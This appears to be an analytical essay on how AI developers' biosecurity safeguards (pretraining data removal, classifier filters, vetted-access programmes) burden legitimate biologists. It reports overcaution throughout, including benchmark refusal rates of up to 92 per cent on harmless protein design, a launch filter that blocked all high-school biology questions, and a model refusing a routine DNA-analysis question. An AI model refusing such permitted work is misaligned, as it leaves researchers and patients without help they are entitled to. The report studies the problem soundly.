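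Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claims. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the company for relying largely on subjective evidence to judge a later model's chemical and biological risk. It also objects that the company disclosed no independent assessment of this risk, although it had let outsiders examine the model for several other risks.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company's findings met with some scepticism. A developer may not be able to tell from a conversation whether a scientist means harm or is studying a disease,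 so it can't reliably count how often its safeguards prevent misuse and how often they wrongly block legitimate research.

### Removing data before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained some language models from scratch on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A keyword search cleared more than 90 per cent of documents, and in some versions a small classifier then checked the flagged ones. The screening took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which was less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

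The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics, and this effect was more durable than that of safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, although the models were small by current standards, at 6.9 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently. Mistakes in choosing which data to remove could also be harder to fix, because the developer has to retrain the model to restore the missing knowledge, whereas it can simply loosen a filter that refuses too many requests.

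It is less clear how much the filtering hinders biologists. For the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that contained at least two keywords, about 8.4 per cent of the total. One keyword was "pathogen", so this rule presumably removed plenty of ordinary medical text. In the final phase, they used the classifier to recheck the documents flagged by keywords, which cut the share removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent.

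O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models on harmless biology, using school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the material they had removed. But a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss of knowledge in those two subjects.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded a narrower range of data. They left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants but kept those that infect only bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design bacteria-infecting viruses, 16 of which infected and killed bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The exclusion did not prevent this research, but Evo 2 would presumably be much less helpful to a team working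 on a vaccine against a human virus.

In February 2026, more than 100 researchers proposed that governments restrict access to a small set of new and sensitive pathogen data, much as they do with health records, and leave most biological data open. One of them, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, noted that no expert-backed framework identifies which data are dangerous, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Developers must decide for themselves, and a cautious one will remove too much, as O'Brien's team deliberately did. An agreed list could hinder biologists less without giving up much protection.

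### Filters and wrongful refusals

A filter is usually a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. A newer version increases computing power by about 1 per cent and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. It needs less computing power because, like the monitors that Sheth and colleagues proposed, it runs its most compute-intensive check only on suspicious exchanges.

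By these measures, the safeguards now place almost no burden on the developer. They may still hinder biologists, because the refusal rate is an average over all kinds of queries. Suppose one harmless query in 1,000 is about protein design, and a filter blocks half of those and no other harmless queries. It would wrongly refuse only 0.05 per cent of harmless queries overall, but protein designers couldn't rely on the model.

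*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often 19 AI models refused protein design requests. It used 47 sets of three research requests. The requests in each set described the same task, but one involved a protein from a harmless source, one from a riskier microbe, and one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The study also included 15 openly harmful requests that any model should refuse. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models.

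| Model, May 2026 | Harmless protein | Dangerous pathogen or toxin | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |

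All six models refused nearly every openly harmful request, but their refusal rates for harmless work ranged from 3 to 92 per cent. A developer can therefore stop the most blatant misuse without turning away most protein designers. The 15 harmful requests had no medical purpose, so the results can't show how well a model handles ambiguous ones.

The right figure for the middle column is harder to determine. When Weidener and colleagues score how well a model tells risk levels apart, they count a refusal there as correct. But one of these requests is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how some antidotes work, so a model that helped a laboratory design an antidote would lose marks.

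Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Weidener's team found no corresponding gain in safety, but its test could not have detected one because the older version already refused every request used to measure safety. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and used other AI systems to judge the answers. They had also encountered such refusals in their own work, which may be why they looked for them.

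A refusal disrupts work more when a model runs a chain of tasks by itself, because someone has to notice that the chain has stopped and restart it. Anthropic's models refused about 10 per cent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 84 per cent of those to design an enzyme. Even at the lower rate, a five-step chain would stop early about 41 per cent of the time if refusals were independent.

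### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and sent to an older model instead. This drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In an informal test by seconds0.pages.dev in June, Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, while the older model answered all 120.

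Getting the older model's answer matters more to a chemist designing a drug than to a student with a school question, who loses almost nothing. The chemist loses whatever the better model would have added, and that loss grows as the gap between the models widens.

Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. It released the model with a broad filter instead, which let programmers and other users start at once while biologists waited. In August, after consulting outside experts, the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. In the company's own tests, the change cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Students and clinicians probably gained most, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic does not say how many of the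 remaining blocked requests are harmless.

The improvement did not carry over to every later model. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a September test that asked models about removing human DNA from patients' samples, which makes microbes easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and the models from other companies answered. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, gave Opus 5's report 75 per cent and the two best reports 85 per cent.

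This was one question with one grader, and the refusal hardly hindered the researchers because they had good alternatives. Inconsistent refusals might be harder for them to plan around. According to bede.im, in one week Claude refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run programmes that give vetted users access to capabilities that filters block for others. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It offers less restricted models to select institutions that already have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls. A second scheme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires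 organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses.

Such an application is a minor burden for a large company, but eligibility is a bigger obstacle for others. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, in April 2026, it reserved access for organisations with strong security that do legitimate research to improve health, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Users also had to be business customers in the United States, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports. Moderna, which makes vaccines, was among the first partners. A university laboratory in Nairobi could not have joined, however careful it was. The researchers who proposed restricting pathogen data had warned against excluding scientists from poorer institutions and countries.

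OpenAI later added a biodefence programme. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company pays for access for selected developers working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. This eases the burden of the safeguards for some of the people whose work would limit the damage if the safeguards failed.

Anthropic's programme took longer to open. In June, only selected partners and biology researchers could use Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards relaxed, according to HLTH (2026). In late August, *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme that Anthropic was setting up with the US government. When Fable 5.1 launched in September, *Made with Fable 5.1* still said that enrolment would open "soon". The company now takes applications through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to its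 product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most biologists therefore waited about three months or longer before they could apply.

The loss to medicine in that time is uncertain. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes using its Mythos and Opus models for tasks from the early stages of drug development. It adds that many of the obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations, which a better model would not remove. Axios reported that, as of April, no drug designed entirely by AI had passed the large phase 3 trials that usually precede approval. Those trials take years, so patients have probably lost little so far from a three-month wait. They could lose more if newer models are much better at finding drugs.

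The companies that decide who gets access may also compete with the applicants. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory and bought a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio, for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a drug company might hesitate to describe its plans to a possible rival to get past a filter. If a public body vetted applicants instead, they would not have to reveal their plans to the developer. A small laboratory could also apply once, rather than to each developer, if several developers accepted the public body's decision.
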